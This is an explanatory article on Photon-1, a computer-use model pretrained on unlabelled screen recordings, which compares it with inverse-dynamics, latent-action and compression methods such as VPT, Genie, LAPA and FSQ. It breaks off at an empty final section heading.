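# Photon-1: a computer-use model pretrained on video without action labels

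## What Photon-1 is and why missing action labels matter

Photon-1 is an AI model that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Induction Labs, a startup in San Francisco, announced it in late August 2026. The company trained it mainly on video recordings of people using computers. In this first and largest stage of training, Photon-1 learned to predict the next image in each recording, without any record of what the people clicked or typed or any written description of what they were doing. Induction Labs then taught it to produce clicks and keystrokes, using a much smaller set of examples.

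The company argues that a model able to predict how a person's screen will change has already learned a good deal about how to do the task. It calls such a system an imagination model and calls the system's knowledge of human behaviour an implicit policy. If this is right, developers could train agents directly on the enormous stock of ordinary screen recordings and would need far fewer of the specially made recordings they now pay for.

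### The company and the release

Induction Labs was founded in 2025. Extruct's *Y Combinator S25 Companies*, a directory of startups that the accelerator Y Combinator backed in summer 2025, lists Jonathan Li, the chief executive, and Jeffrey Li, the chief technology officer, as the founders and puts the staff at ten people or fewer. VCBacked's *Induction Labs* (2025), an investor database entry, shows a single funding round of $500,000 in September 2025.

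In 2025, Induction Labs' home page described its staff as researchers who had built reinforcement learning infrastructure at Cohere, a developer of language models, and had worked on Cohere's Command models. The company wanted computer use to be fast as well as reliable. The best systems at the time took up to tens of seconds per action, which it considered unusable for real work, and it aimed for less than one second. It said it was willing to abandon the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models, to reach that speed, but Photon-1 is a transformer. The published figures for Photon-1 cover accuracy, training computation and running cost. Coverage of the release gives no time per action, so it is hard to tell how close the company is to its original target.

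The release date comes from an article by the AI news site MarkTechPost, which places the release in the previous week. The site gmagazine had reposted the article by 31 August 2026. Induction Labs published a technical write-up and a thread on the social network X, but not the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). It also offered no licence to use Photon-1 and no API through which outsiders could send it tasks. The company compared Photon-1 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on an internal benchmark. Outside researchers can therefore examine the method as Induction Labs describes it, but they cannot run the model or repeat the comparison. The lack of public access seems slightly at odds with the company's home page, which said that widely used products should drive the research.

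### How a computer-use agent works

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through the same screen, mouse and keyboard that a person uses, so it needs no special connection to the programs it controls. It receives an image of the screen, produces an action, and then receives a new image showing the result. VentureBeat's *OpenAGI emerges from stealth with an AI agent* describes one example, OpenAGI's model Lux, which interprets screenshots and carries out actions across desktop applications.

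Suppose a user asks an agent to rename a file from "draft.txt" to "report.txt". On a typical desktop, the exchange might go like this.

| Step | On the screen | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A folder window containing an icon named draft.txt | Click the icon |
| 2 | The same window, with the icon highlighted | Press F2 |
| 3 | The file name in an editable box, with "draft" selected | Type "report" |
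| 4 | The box, now containing report.txt | Press Enter |
| 5 | The icon, now named report.txt | Stop |

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. At step 2, a good policy for this task gives a high probability to pressing F2, some probability to clicking the right mouse button (which opens a menu with a "Rename" command), and almost none to closing the window. A policy is written π(a | s, g), the probability of action a given the screen s and the goal g. In practice, the situation usually includes some earlier screens, because one image may not show what the agent has already done.

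The whole table is a trajectory, a sequence of screens paired with the actions taken. Researchers write it as s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on up to the last screen. Each entry in the right-hand column is an action label, a record of what the person or agent did at that moment. Action labels usually record key presses, mouse clicks, cursor movements and scrolling, according to *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* by the research group p(doom).

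The simplest way to train an agent on labelled trajectories is imitation. The developer shows the model a screen sₜ and a goal g, checks how much probability the model gave to the action aₜ that the person took, and adjusts the model to raise that probability. Over a whole trajectory, training increases the sum of log π(aₜ | sₜ, g) over all steps t, and every term in that sum includes the person's action.

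Without its right-hand column, the table is a screen recording, with screens s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on but no actions. The developer can't calculate any term of the sum from it, however long the recording is. The developer can still measure how well a model predicts each screen from the ones before it, and Induction Labs built Photon-1's pretraining on that measurement.

An observer can sometimes guess a missing action label from the images. A highlighted icon, for example, suggests a click. Other actions are harder to infer. If the recording keeps only one frame a second, pressing F2 and quickly using the right-click menu may produce the same two frames. Copying text with a keyboard shortcut usually changes nothing on the screen, though the copied text may appear somewhere else a minute later. Some developers train a separate program, called an inverse dynamics model, to infer actions from the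 screens before and after them, but Photon-1's pretraining doesn't include this step.

Text does not have this problem, which helps explain why language models came first. A written document is a record of its author's actions, one word after another. A language model that learns to predict the next word is therefore learning a policy for writing, with the text itself as the labels. A screen recording, by contrast, shows only the results of the user's actions.

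### Why labelled recordings are scarce

Action labels are easy to record. The operating system receives every click and keystroke, and a small program can save them with timestamps. But someone has to install that program before recording starts, because nobody can recover an exact log from a finished video. Few people have a reason to do so. Someone who uploads a spreadsheet tutorial wants viewers to see the spreadsheet, and a complete keyboard log would also capture passwords and private messages.

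Developers therefore pay people to make labelled recordings. Standard Intelligence, another company that trains computer-use models on video, reports on si.inc that it had 40,000 hours of screen recordings with labels from contractors. Its full corpus had 11 million hours of video, 275 times as much.

Induction Labs says on its home page that today's language models owe their success to the writing that billions of people produced over four decades of internet use, and that computer use had never had data on that scale. For Photon-1, the company started with an index of 2 billion publicly available videos and found about 2 million usable screen recordings.

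Robotics companies make much the same case. In *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026), Runway, known for its video generation models, argues that real-world robot data is too scarce and expensive to collect in the amounts a general-purpose robot needs, while people film and upload more of everyday life each day than any robotics laboratory could record. Runway and Induction Labs both have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Standard Intelligence's figures clearly show the imbalance.

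It is less clear how much the imbalance mattered for Photon-1. Its final pretraining set amounts to about 18 years of video at one frame per second, or roughly 160,000 hours, which is only four times what Standard Intelligence's contractors labelled. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Induction Labs had already removed redundant frames and the original footage was longer. A large AI company could afford to commission that much labelled work, but it would be a serious expense for a small startup. At an assumed ten dollars an hour, 160,000 hours would cost $1.6 million, more than three times the funding that VCBacked lists for Induction Labs. The case for unlabelled video is stronger at millions of hours, where paying for labels becomes impractical for almost anyone. Photon-1 is an early trial of the method at a much smaller scale.

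### The three stages of training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a large amount of data. Photon-1 was pretrained to predict screen recordings. A separate component first compresses each frame into a short code, and the model predicts the units of that code, called latent tokens, one after another instead of predicting individual pixels.

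Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more specific dataset. Induction Labs used fewer than 35,000 computer-use trajectories that included action labels to teach Photon-1 how to read instructions and output clicks and keystrokes.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to a reward. Photon-1 practised on virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a server, and a program checked each result. In the file-renaming example, such a program could check that the folder contains report.txt and no longer contains draft.txt. This training needs no human demonstrations, but it works badly on a model that almost never succeeds by chance, because a model that receives no rewards has nothing to learn from. The earlier stages therefore have to train the model until some of its attempts succeed.

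The network that goes through these stages is labeled "106B-A5B" because it has 106 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and about 5 billion of them are active at a time. Photon-1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that many of its layers contain alternative subnetworks, called "experts". A small routing network sends each token to only a few experts, so each token uses less than 5 percent of the parameters. Computation per token depends mostly on the active parameters, so Photon-1 needs about as much computation as a far smaller model, but the computer serving it must still hold all 106 billion parameters in memory.

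### What "no labels" covers

Descriptions of Photon-1 as a model trained with no text supervision and no action labels are accurate for pretraining and for nothing after it.

The reported figures support this claim for pretraining. According to gmagazine, the dataset contains 552 billion tokens and 575 million frames, each compressed into 960 tokens. Multiplying the number of frames by the tokens per frame gives 552 billion, so the codes for the frames account for the entire dataset, give or take rounding, and leave almost no room for captions, transcripts of narration or keyboard logs. Induction Labs also pretrained Photon-1 from scratch, so it did not inherit any knowledge from an existing language model, as many computer-use agents do.

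Photon-1 was trained without text supervision, but the screens in its training video are full of text, including menus, file names, error messages, emails, web pages and code. The compression is meant to keep this text legible, and predicting the next frame while somebody is typing includes predicting what the next words will look like. Photon-1 may well have learned some reading and some language this way, from the appearance of words on a screen, whereas a language model receives words as separate symbols.

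Video without action labels still contains human guidance. The people in the recordings mostly knew what they were trying to do, and many were demonstrating it for an audience. Their choices are visible in the order of the frames, even though their keystrokes are not. A model would learn much less about completing tasks from unlabeled recordings of random clicking.

The training stages after pretraining use both kinds of supervision. The fine-tuning trajectories contain written instructions and recorded actions, and the reward in reinforcement learning indicates whether the model has succeeded. The virtual machines also included a copy of ChatGPT built by Induction Labs, and during reinforcement learning Photon-1 learned to open it and use it to draft documents and answer factual questions. On those tasks, part of the finished agent's ability comes from a separate, text-trained language model.

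All reported scores for Photon-1, including those on games and simulated physics, come from fine-tuned versions of the model. Measuring how much the unlabelled video contributed therefore requires comparing Photon-1 with a similar model that had the same fine-tuning but no video pretraining. Induction Labs reports such a comparison for checkers and billiards.

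## Recovering actions from video with inverse dynamics and latent actions

Before Photon-1, developers who wanted to train agents on unlabelled video usually trained one model to infer what the person in a recording had clicked or typed, used it to label a large collection of videos, and trained a second model to imitate the labelled actions. In a related family of methods, the model learns its own codes for actions instead of using real labels. Both approaches are alternatives to Photon-1's method, and experiments with them have produced evidence about how much an agent can learn from video.

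### Labelling video with an inverse dynamics model

The developer first trains an inverse dynamics model on a modest number of recordings that have complete logs of clicks and keystrokes. In its simplest form, this model estimates p(aₜ | sₜ, sₜ₊₁), the probability of action aₜ given the current screen sₜ and the next screen sₜ₊₁. It is called "inverse" because a forward model predicts the next screen from the current screen and an action.

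The developer then runs the inverse model over a much larger set of ordinary videos and stores its best guess of the action at each moment. These guesses, called pseudo-labels, fill in the missing actions, so the developer can train a policy on them by ordinary imitation. The policy receives only the present and past screens, because an agent can't see future screens while it works.

The method depends on inferring a past action being easier than predicting the next one. In the file-renaming example, a policy at step 2 receives a screen with a highlighted icon and has to predict what the person will do next. The person might open the file, delete it, drag it elsewhere or rename it, depending on an intention that the screen may not reveal. An inverse model also receives the following screen, in which the file name has become an editable box, and only has to infer what the person did to produce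 that change. The developer can therefore train the inverse model on the scarce labelled recordings and use the plentiful video to train the policy.

### From random exploration to Minecraft

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, used this sequence in simulated environments without any human labels. Their agent first took random actions and recorded each one with the states before and after it. It learned an inverse model from these records, used the model to infer an expert's actions from a recording of states alone, and imitated them. The method's weakness is that random actions reach few interesting situations. The agent can improve its inverse model by practising what it has imitated so far, but Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that this can become very slow if the agent explores poorly. At OpenAI, they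 paid contractors to play the video game Minecraft and recorded every key press and mouse movement.

The contractors produced 1,962 hours of labelled play. An inverse model trained on it correctly identified 90.6 percent of key presses in recordings it had not trained on, and explained 97 percent of the variation in mouse movement. Baker and colleagues used the model to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web. They also tested the assumption that inverse dynamics is easier than imitation, and found that the inverse model used labelled data about 100 times more efficiently than a policy trained on the same recordings. In a smaller experiment, policies trained on the inverse model's labels stopped improving once that model had about 100 hours of labelled play, so 1,962 hours was more than they needed.

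The resulting policy played poorly, making an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. It was far more useful as a starting point for reinforcement learning. The task was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, which requires a long chain of earlier steps. Reinforcement learning from a randomly initialised network earned almost no reward. Starting from the video-trained policy, after it had further imitated videos from the early part of the game, the agent made the pickaxe in 2.5 percent of attempts, compared with 12 percent for human players with the same goal. Photon-1 relies on the same effect, since its final stage of training also needs a model that sometimes succeeds.

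Baker and colleagues considered the alternative that Induction Labs later chose. They argued that a model trained to generate video would gain only useful internal representations, whereas a model trained on pseudo-labels learns to act during pretraining. This was a general argument, not an experimental finding. Induction Labs rejects it, and Photon-1 is interesting largely as a test of whether the company is right.

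### Three systems for computer use

*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Hong Kong and Alibaba's Qwen group, adapted the method to software tutorials on YouTube. It split the inverse model into two parts, both versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model for images and text. The first part, trained on 154 hours of recordings with input logs, finds each action and its timing, such as a click between 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. The second receives that short clip and fills in the coordinates of the click or the text that the person typed. OpenAI's GPT-5 then wrote a short rationale for each action, based on the screens and the tutorial's narration. The pipeline turned 39,000 videos into 1.52 million steps, or about 39 per video.

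The researchers trained an agent on these steps and then on a smaller set of human-annotated trajectories. They tested it on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of several hundred tasks on a Linux desktop. An agent trained only on the annotated data completed 9.3 percent of the tasks. The agent also trained on the videos completed 14.1 percent when it could take 20 actions per task and 15.8 percent when it could take 50. The extra actions made no difference to the first agent. With half the video data the score was 13.3 percent, so that half accounted for most of the gain.

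This is good evidence that mined tutorials help, but it doesn't separate the effect of the action labels from the effect of everything that came with them. The second agent had more training overall, saw many more applications and learned from GPT-5's rationales. It also never had to predict an image, because Lu and colleagues calculated the training error only on the text (the rationales and actions) and used the screens as context. In contrast, Photon-1 predicts only the screens during pretraining.

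*Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) avoided human labels even for the inverse model. The researchers, from Google and Ohio State University, had an automated browser visit web pages, perform random actions and save a screenshot before and after each one. It collected about 600,000 examples in three and a half days. This method is close to the random exploration of 2018, and it probably works better on the web than it would in Minecraft because a random click on a web page often does something. The small inverse model receives two consecutive screenshots and chooses among clicking, releasing the mouse button, scrolling, typing, waiting and moving the pointer, with coordinates or text where needed.

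The model got both the action and its details right 91.7 percent of the time on web pages held back for testing, compared with 70.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team then ran it on 53,125 tutorials covering 69 applications and obtained one trajectory per tutorial. Fine-tuning on these trajectories raised the OSWorld-Verified score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 1.9 to 13.0 percent, and that of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which its developers had already trained for computer use, from 27.3 to 31.1 percent.

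Song and colleagues ran two further experiments on the value of labels. In one, they labelled the same videos with TongUI, an existing pipeline that got 72.3 percent of actions right on their test. Training UI-TARS on those labels lowered its score to 23.8 percent, so bad labels can be worse than no extra training. In the other, they put examples from relevant tutorials into the prompts of existing models. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 19.0 percent of tasks without examples and 18.4 percent when the examples contained only frames, so frames alone apparently didn't help. Adding the actions raised the completion rate to 20.1 percent, and adding written reasoning raised it to 22.0 percent. But reading a few examples at run time is very different from training on hundreds of millions of frames, so this result is only weak evidence against Photon-1.

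Automatic labelling saves only a modest amount of money at this scale. Song and colleagues cite AgentNet, a hand-labelled dataset of 22,000 tasks that cost $32,000, or about $1.45 per task. At that price, 53,125 hand-labelled trajectories would cost about $77,000. Automatic labelling matters much more for a corpus like the one in Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, which introduces the FDM-1 model.

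Standard Intelligence trained an inverse model on its 40,000 hours of contractor recordings and used it to label its 11-million-hour corpus. It then trained FDM-1 on a portion of the labelled video. FDM-1 uses continuous video at 30 frames per second, while the other two agents use separate screenshots, and a specialised video encoder lets it process more than an hour of video at a time. At each moment it predicts the next action from the earlier frames and actions. An action can be pressing or releasing a single key, scrolling, or moving the mouse by a small amount. Like Induction Labs with Photon-1, the company did not start from a pretrained language model.

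The inverse model labels a stretch of video in several passes. It receives all the frames, with blanks where the actions belong, and estimates the action for each blank. It fills in its most confident guesses, then estimates the rest again with those as context, so an obvious key press can help settle a doubtful one nearby. When Standard Intelligence tried a more conventional training method for the same task, typos were extremely common in the labels.

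The company also compared policies trained on machine-made labels with policies trained on the contractors' own logs. The policies trained on machine-made labels did better on tests of mouse control, such as hitting a target, but improved more slowly at typing, which the company attributes to errors by the inverse model. The contractor dataset was so small that training soon repeated it, so the advantage on mouse tasks may come as much from the amount of video as from the quality of the labels. These are internal tests, and the company gives no OSWorld score to compare with the other two systems.

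### Where the labels go wrong

An inverse model can recover only the actions that leave a trace in the video. In recordings where the actions were known, the detector built by Lu and colleagues found about 70 percent of them overall, including 80 percent of scrolls and 76 percent of clicks but only 8 percent of isolated key presses. In a separate check on YouTube tutorials, human reviewers judged the details correct in 65.8 percent of cases. Multiplying the 70 and 65.8 percent rates suggests that a little under half of the actions in a typical tutorial enter the training data with the right details. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different samples.

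A policy can learn despite many random labelling errors, because they tend to cancel out. The detector's errors, however, are skewed against key presses. The test recordings contained 842 isolated key presses, but the detector reported only 177, and most of those reports were wrong. An agent that imitates these labels will see far fewer key presses than people make, and will probably learn to favour the mouse.

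The inverse model in *Watch and Learn* has no label for keyboard shortcuts. Its training examples come from browsing sessions that rarely included them, and the pipeline discards any example in which fewer than 50 pixels changed, except deliberate waits. Song and colleagues say that most shortcuts have a menu or toolbar equivalent, so the agent can still do nearly every task. This is a fair answer about the agent's abilities, but when the person in a tutorial uses a shortcut, the resulting trajectory still has a gap or a wrong action at that point.

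Copying and pasting causes the most trouble. Suppose someone selects an address in an email, presses Ctrl+C, and pastes the address into a form a minute later. A model that receives only two frames can't detect the copy and may well label the paste as typing. An agent trained on that trajectory would learn to type an address at that point, but not to copy it from the email first. The inverse model from p(doom) receives ten screenshots at five per second, about two seconds of video, and would usually miss the connection between the copy and the paste too.

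FDM-1's inverse model uses a much longer stretch of video, including minutes of history. It also uses frames from after each action because, as Standard Intelligence points out, nobody can label a copy until the pasted text appears. For example, if a block of text appears in a form all at once, and the person had selected the same text in an email a minute earlier, the model can label both the copy and the paste. The company says this gives it high confidence in the sequence of actions for almost any video.

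More history does not help if the copied text never appeared in the recording before it was pasted. The person may have copied it before the recording began, or on a second monitor that was not recorded. The model may still label the paste correctly, because the text appears suddenly. But the trajectory then shows somebody pasting without having copied anything, and a policy trained on it learns to do the same. Photon-1's method also has this problem, because a model that predicts frames would have to predict text that cannot be inferred from the earlier frames.

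### Letting the model invent its own action codes

A latent action is a code that a model learns to represent whatever changed between two frames. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, used latent actions to turn video of platform games into playable worlds. Its encoder takes the frames so far and the next frame, and outputs a code. A decoder then tries to reconstruct the next frame using only the earlier frames and the code. The two train together, with the sole objective of making the reconstruction as close as possible to the real frame.

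The code has to be small. If it could hold a whole image, the encoder would pass the next frame to the decoder, and the model would learn nothing about actions. Bruce and colleagues allowed only eight different codes, which is three bits of information. The decoder can already predict most of the next frame from the previous ones, because the background and the characters rarely change much. The three bits are therefore most useful for encoding what the decoder can't predict, which in a game is largely what the player did. When the researchers trained a version on robot video, individual codes came to represent movements such as down, up and left, and kept those meanings across scenes.

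The researchers also used these codes to train an agent. They took recordings of expert play in CoinRun, a platform game almost certainly absent from Genie's 30,000 hours of training video, labelled them with latent actions, and trained a policy to predict the codes. They then used a small set of real action labels to match each code to a control. With 200 labelled samples, the agent solved as many levels as a policy trained on the experts' true actions.

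The encoder does much the same job as an inverse dynamics model, since both infer the cause of a change. An inverse dynamics model needs labelled examples to learn to output clicks and keystrokes. The encoder learns without labels, but someone must map its latent codes to real controls before a computer can use them.

Photon-1 uses plain frame prediction, which has no separate code for actions. The model estimates p(sₜ₊₁ | s₁, …, sₜ), the probability of the next frame given all the earlier ones, so it has to predict both the person's action and the computer's response. Induction Labs' argument for an implicit policy depends on this joint prediction. A latent-action decoder instead receives the action as a compressed code and predicts only the response. To get a policy, the developer has to train another model to predict those codes.

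*Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (Ye, Jang and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these approaches on the same robot tasks. The paper's own method, LAPA, learns latent actions from video, trains a vision-language model to predict them from an image and an instruction, then fine-tunes that model on a small number of real robot trajectories. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in Language Table, a simulation in which a robot pushes blocks. The pretraining videos come from the same simulation in the first two results columns and from real robots in the last.

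| Pretraining | Same simulation, 1,000 labelled trajectories | Same simulation, 7,000 labelled trajectories of one task type | Real-robot video, 1,000 labelled trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on robot video | 15.6 | 27.2 | 15.6 |
| Video generation, with a separate inverse model (UniPi) | 22.0 | 20.8 | 13.6 |
| Pseudo-labels from an inverse model (the VPT method) | 44.0 | 72.0 | 18.0 |
| Latent actions (LAPA) | 62.0 | 73.2 | 33.6 |
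| True action labels | 77.0 | 77.0 | 64.8 |

Latent actions did best among the methods without true labels when labelled data was scarce. With 7,000 labelled trajectories, the inverse model became more accurate and the VPT method caught up. Most entries have standard errors of roughly 7 to 14 points, so small differences in the table mean little. True labels kept a wide lead when the pretraining video came from a different setting.

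UniPi's weak results are relevant to Photon-1 because both models learn by predicting future frames. But UniPi also used a different kind of network from the other entries in the table, so its low scores can't be put down to frame prediction alone. UniPi generates a video of the task being done and uses a separate inverse model to infer the actions. Ye and colleagues report that its video generator often produced wrong plans for longer tasks. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models* (2026) treats pairing a video model with an inverse model as one of the two main ways to use unlabelled demonstrations, alongside pseudo-labelling. Photon-1 is closer to the pairing, since it predicts the next screen before it outputs an action, but it does both with a single network.

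Frame prediction and latent actions can also work together. In *ViPRA*, Routray, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a video-language model to predict both a future frame and the latent actions leading up to it, using the sum of the two errors. They then attached a component that turns the model's output into smooth robot movements, and trained it on 100 to 200 demonstrations by human operators. The system beat the strongest earlier methods by 16 percent on a simulated benchmark and by 13 percent on real robots. The team contrasts its approach with earlier latent-action work, which trained models to choose actions but not to predict their results.

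It is unclear how well latent actions would transfer to computers, because Genie, LAPA and ViPRA learned from games, robots and people handling objects. Eight codes may be enough for a platform game, but a click can land on any of thousands of places on a screen. *ReLAP* (2026) describes a move from small sets of codes towards continuous values that can represent finer motion. But a larger code also has more room for changes that the person did not cause. Ye and colleagues found that their codes captured camera movement as well as deliberate actions. The desktop equivalent would be a notification appearing or an advertisement playing.

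### Doing without labels on a predictable machine

Standard Intelligence built its main recipe around action labels, but it says in a footnote that they are not strictly necessary for prediction, because computers are nearly deterministic. The same action in the same situation almost always has the same result. For example, pressing the K key in a text box produces a "k", so a model that receives the frame with the new letter already has most of the information in the label.

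The company used this observation in small-scale experiments. A model trained on little data tends to overfit, or memorise particular examples and do worse on new ones. Standard Intelligence hid some of the action records during training and reports that this slowed the overfitting, presumably because the model had to rely more on the frames when the actions were missing. The footnote gives no figures, and the company kept labels in its main recipe.

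The footnote partly supports Induction Labs. Determinism means that an action leads to only one possible next screen. Recovering the action from the screen also requires different actions to have visibly different results, and on a computer they don't always. An agent that only needs to rename a file can use either F2 or the right-click menu, so the ambiguity between them is harmless. Copying is a more serious problem because it is invisible in the video. A model trained only on frames has to learn from the later paste that a copy came first, and it needs a long enough stretch of video to connect the two.

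## Selecting and compressing the screen recordings

The length of video that Photon-1 can learn from at once depends on which frames Induction Labs kept and how much it compressed them.

### From 2 billion videos to 575 million frames

Induction Labs kept only the screen recordings in its index, roughly 2 million videos, or about one in a thousand. It sampled them at one frame per second and removed redundant frames with its own keyframe detection model. This left 575 million frames, an average of about 288 per recording, equivalent to a little under five minutes at one frame per second.

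Coverage of the release doesn't explain how the company recognised screen recordings or what else it rejected. People mostly publish recordings to teach or demonstrate something, so payroll systems and hospital booking software will be rare in public video. Many recordings are also edited. Cutting out a mistake or a long wait makes the screen jump for no visible reason and leaves the model with fewer examples of the recoveries that a working agent has to make.

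The case for removing redundant frames is strong. A presenter may talk for twenty seconds over a motionless spreadsheet, which produces twenty nearly identical frames at one frame per second. If they all stay in the dataset, a model can score well on most of them by predicting that nothing will change, and the developer spends a lot of compute training it to copy the previous frame.

The filter may also leave uneven gaps between frames. If Induction Labs sampled the video first and then deleted near-duplicates, two neighbouring frames could be one second apart or twenty. The gaps would be more even if the keyframe model chose the most useful frame within each second, or cut out whole motionless passages. It is unclear from the coverage which method was used, or whether the model receives a timestamp with each frame.

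This matters most when the user has to wait. If the filter drops most frames of a 40-second download because only a thin progress bar moves, the download seems to finish almost immediately after the click, and a model could learn to expect the file right away. Photon-1's later reinforcement learning ran in real time, which may have corrected such errors, at least for the tasks it trained on.

### Consent, copyright and private data

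Coverage of Photon-1 describes the videos as publicly available but doesn't otherwise discuss consent, copyright or private data. It doesn't name the websites or licences involved, or mention any step to remove personal information. Anyone can watch a publicly available video, but whether a company may copy it to train a commercial model depends on the licence, the website's terms and the country's copyright law.

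Screen recordings also expose people who had no part in making them. A tutorial on email filters may show the names of people who wrote to the presenter, and an encoder that keeps text legible will preserve those names. Induction Labs trained on each frame only once, which makes the model less likely to have memorised any particular screen but doesn't rule out memorisation.

Standard Intelligence, the company's closest competitor, discloses little more. Its post *How to Rack 30 Petabytes of Storage* describes the cluster of 2,400 hard drives it set up in San Francisco to hold 90 million hours of video. The post calls the training data "relatively non-sensitive" and says the network set-up would not have been acceptable for customer data. It covers cabling and electricity costs in detail but does not mention consent or copyright.

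### Turning an image into a short code

An uncompressed frame from a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screen takes up 6.2 million bytes. Predicting every pixel would take a lot of computation and be mostly unnecessary, since large areas, such as a white background, are often a single color. Developers therefore often use an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder reduces the image to a short code, the decoder rebuilds the image from that code, and training adjusts both to bring the copy closer to the original.

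The encoder's raw outputs are numbers that can take any value, but a language-style transformer predicts by assigning a probability to each item on a fixed list. Quantization converts the numbers into items from such a list. The older method, vector quantization, learns a codebook of typical vectors and replaces each encoder output with the nearest entry. In practice, many entries go unused, a problem known as codebook collapse.

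Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Scalar Quantization*, replaced the learned codebook with simple rounding. Their encoder produces only a few numbers for each position in the image, usually fewer than ten. Finite scalar quantization (FSQ) limits each number z to a fixed range and then rounds it:

ẑ = round(⌊L/2⌋ · tanh(z))

Here L is the number of allowed values, ⌊L/2⌋ is half of L rounded down, and tanh is an S-shaped function whose output always lies between −1 and 1. With L = 5, the formula becomes round(2 · tanh(z)), which can only be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The researchers' published code then divides by 2. This gives −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1, exactly the five values in Photon-1's code. Four invented outputs show how it works:

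| Encoder output z | 2 · tanh(z) | Rounded | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.58 | 1 | ½ |
| −1.40 | −1.77 | −2 | −1 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.00 | 1.93 | 2 | 1 |

FSQ has no codebook to learn, because every combination of allowed values is a valid code. With d numbers and L allowed values for each, there are Lᵈ codes.

Rounding complicates training. Training depends on working out how a slight change in the network would affect the error, but a slight change in z usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. Mentzer and colleagues used a standard approximation called the straight-through estimator. The network rounds when it computes its output, but the training procedure ignores the rounding when it computes how to adjust the encoder.

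In their tests on small photographs, vector quantization used less than half of its codebook when the codebook had more than 2,048 entries. FSQ used almost all of a codebook with 16,384 entries and more than half of one with 65,536. Models built on FSQ scored 0.5 to 3 percent worse than those built on vector quantization in image generation and related tasks. Later, *CoDiCodec* (2025) used FSQ to compress audio, and *Effect-Driven Skill Abstractions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used it to sort an agent's behaviour into a fixed set of skills.

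### Photon-1's code

Each of Photon-1's latent tokens consists of eight numbers with five possible values each. That makes 5⁸ = 390,625 different tokens, so storing one takes log₂ 390,625, or about 18.6 bits. A frame has 960 tokens, which take about 17,800 bits, or 2.2 kilobytes. At that rate, the entire pretraining set of 575 million frames (552 billion tokens) takes up about 1.3 terabytes. Most of the drives in Standard Intelligence's cluster hold 12 terabytes each, about nine times as much.

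Five values per number is the fewest that Mentzer and colleagues recommend, since they got worse results with fewer. But Photon-1's set of codes is six times larger than the largest they tested, so their findings on how fully FSQ uses its codes don't cover a set that large. They also found that larger sets let the decoder rebuild images more accurately but made the codes harder for a transformer to predict, and that generated images stopped improving at about 4,096 codes. Photon-1 has nearly a hundred times as many. The extra detail is easier to justify for screens than for small photographs, because one wrong digit in a spreadsheet can ruin a task, while a slight blur in a small photograph does no harm.

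When Mentzer and colleagues examined individual codes, they found no evidence that any of them stood for a fixed visual concept. So Photon-1 probably has no single latent token for "button" or "cursor", and a token's meaning probably depends on the tokens around it.

It is doubtful whether 2.2 kilobytes is enough for a crowded screen. Plain text normally takes one byte per character, so a code of this size could hold about 2,200 characters, with no room left for fonts, icons or layout. A full-screen code editor or a large spreadsheet can show more. Ordinary English is predictable enough to fit into much less space, but account numbers and file hashes are not. Induction Labs says its encoding preserves text, layout and changes of state. Coverage of Photon-1 does not include an error rate for reading text back from the codes, which would be the obvious test of that claim.

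### Coding only what changed

Induction Labs addresses this shortage of space with a differential latent encoder. It takes frames in pairs and produces tokens that describe how one frame differs from the other, instead of everything on the screen. In the file-renaming example, pressing F2 turns a file name into an editable box and leaves the rest of the desktop unchanged, so a differential code can use nearly all its capacity on that box. Text that was already on the screen takes up almost no space, so a crowded spreadsheet can fit as long as only a few cells change at a time.

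The saving disappears when the whole screen changes. If the user opens a new program in a full-screen window, the 960 tokens have to describe an entire unfamiliar screen. Standard Intelligence argues that screen recordings differ from other video because the amount of new information varies so much from moment to moment. Moving a cursor over a blank desktop produces almost none, while scrolling through dense text produces a great deal. A code of fixed size, like Photon-1's, must either waste space on the first or lose detail on the second. The keyframe filter removes some of the waste by discarding frames in which nothing happens, but it can't add capacity for the crowded ones.

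The encoder in the video generator Wan 2.1 compresses fourfold in time and by 8 × 8 in space, according to NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*. Film has many frames per second and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so merging several loses little. On the simplest reading of its sampling, Photon-1's frames are at least a second apart, which leaves less repetition to remove. Blurred small text is also acceptable in video generation, as Standard Intelligence points out, but a computer-use agent has to read that text.

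Like Genie's latent actions, the differential code represents what happened between two frames. But Photon-1's code holds about 17,800 bits per frame, compared with Genie's three, so it has room for the computer's response as well as any trace of the person's action.

Several details of the scheme remain unclear, including whether 960 tokens cover a single frame or a pair. The published totals suggest a single frame. If each set of 960 tokens covered a separate pair, 552 billion tokens would represent 1.15 billion frames, or 36 years of video at one frame per second, twice the reported 18. With 960 tokens for each frame, the encoder would pair every frame with the one before it, so consecutive pairs would share a frame.

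It is also unclear how a sequence begins. A list of changes is useless without a starting screen. Ordinary video files store a complete picture every so often, which provides a starting point and stops small errors from piling up. Photon-1 needs some equivalent for the first frame of a recording, for training passages that begin partway through one, and for an agent starting a new task, which has no earlier frame to compare with the current screen. Induction Labs could pair the first frame with a blank image, or its tokens may carry more of the screen's contents than the description suggests.

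### What the hundredfold claim measures

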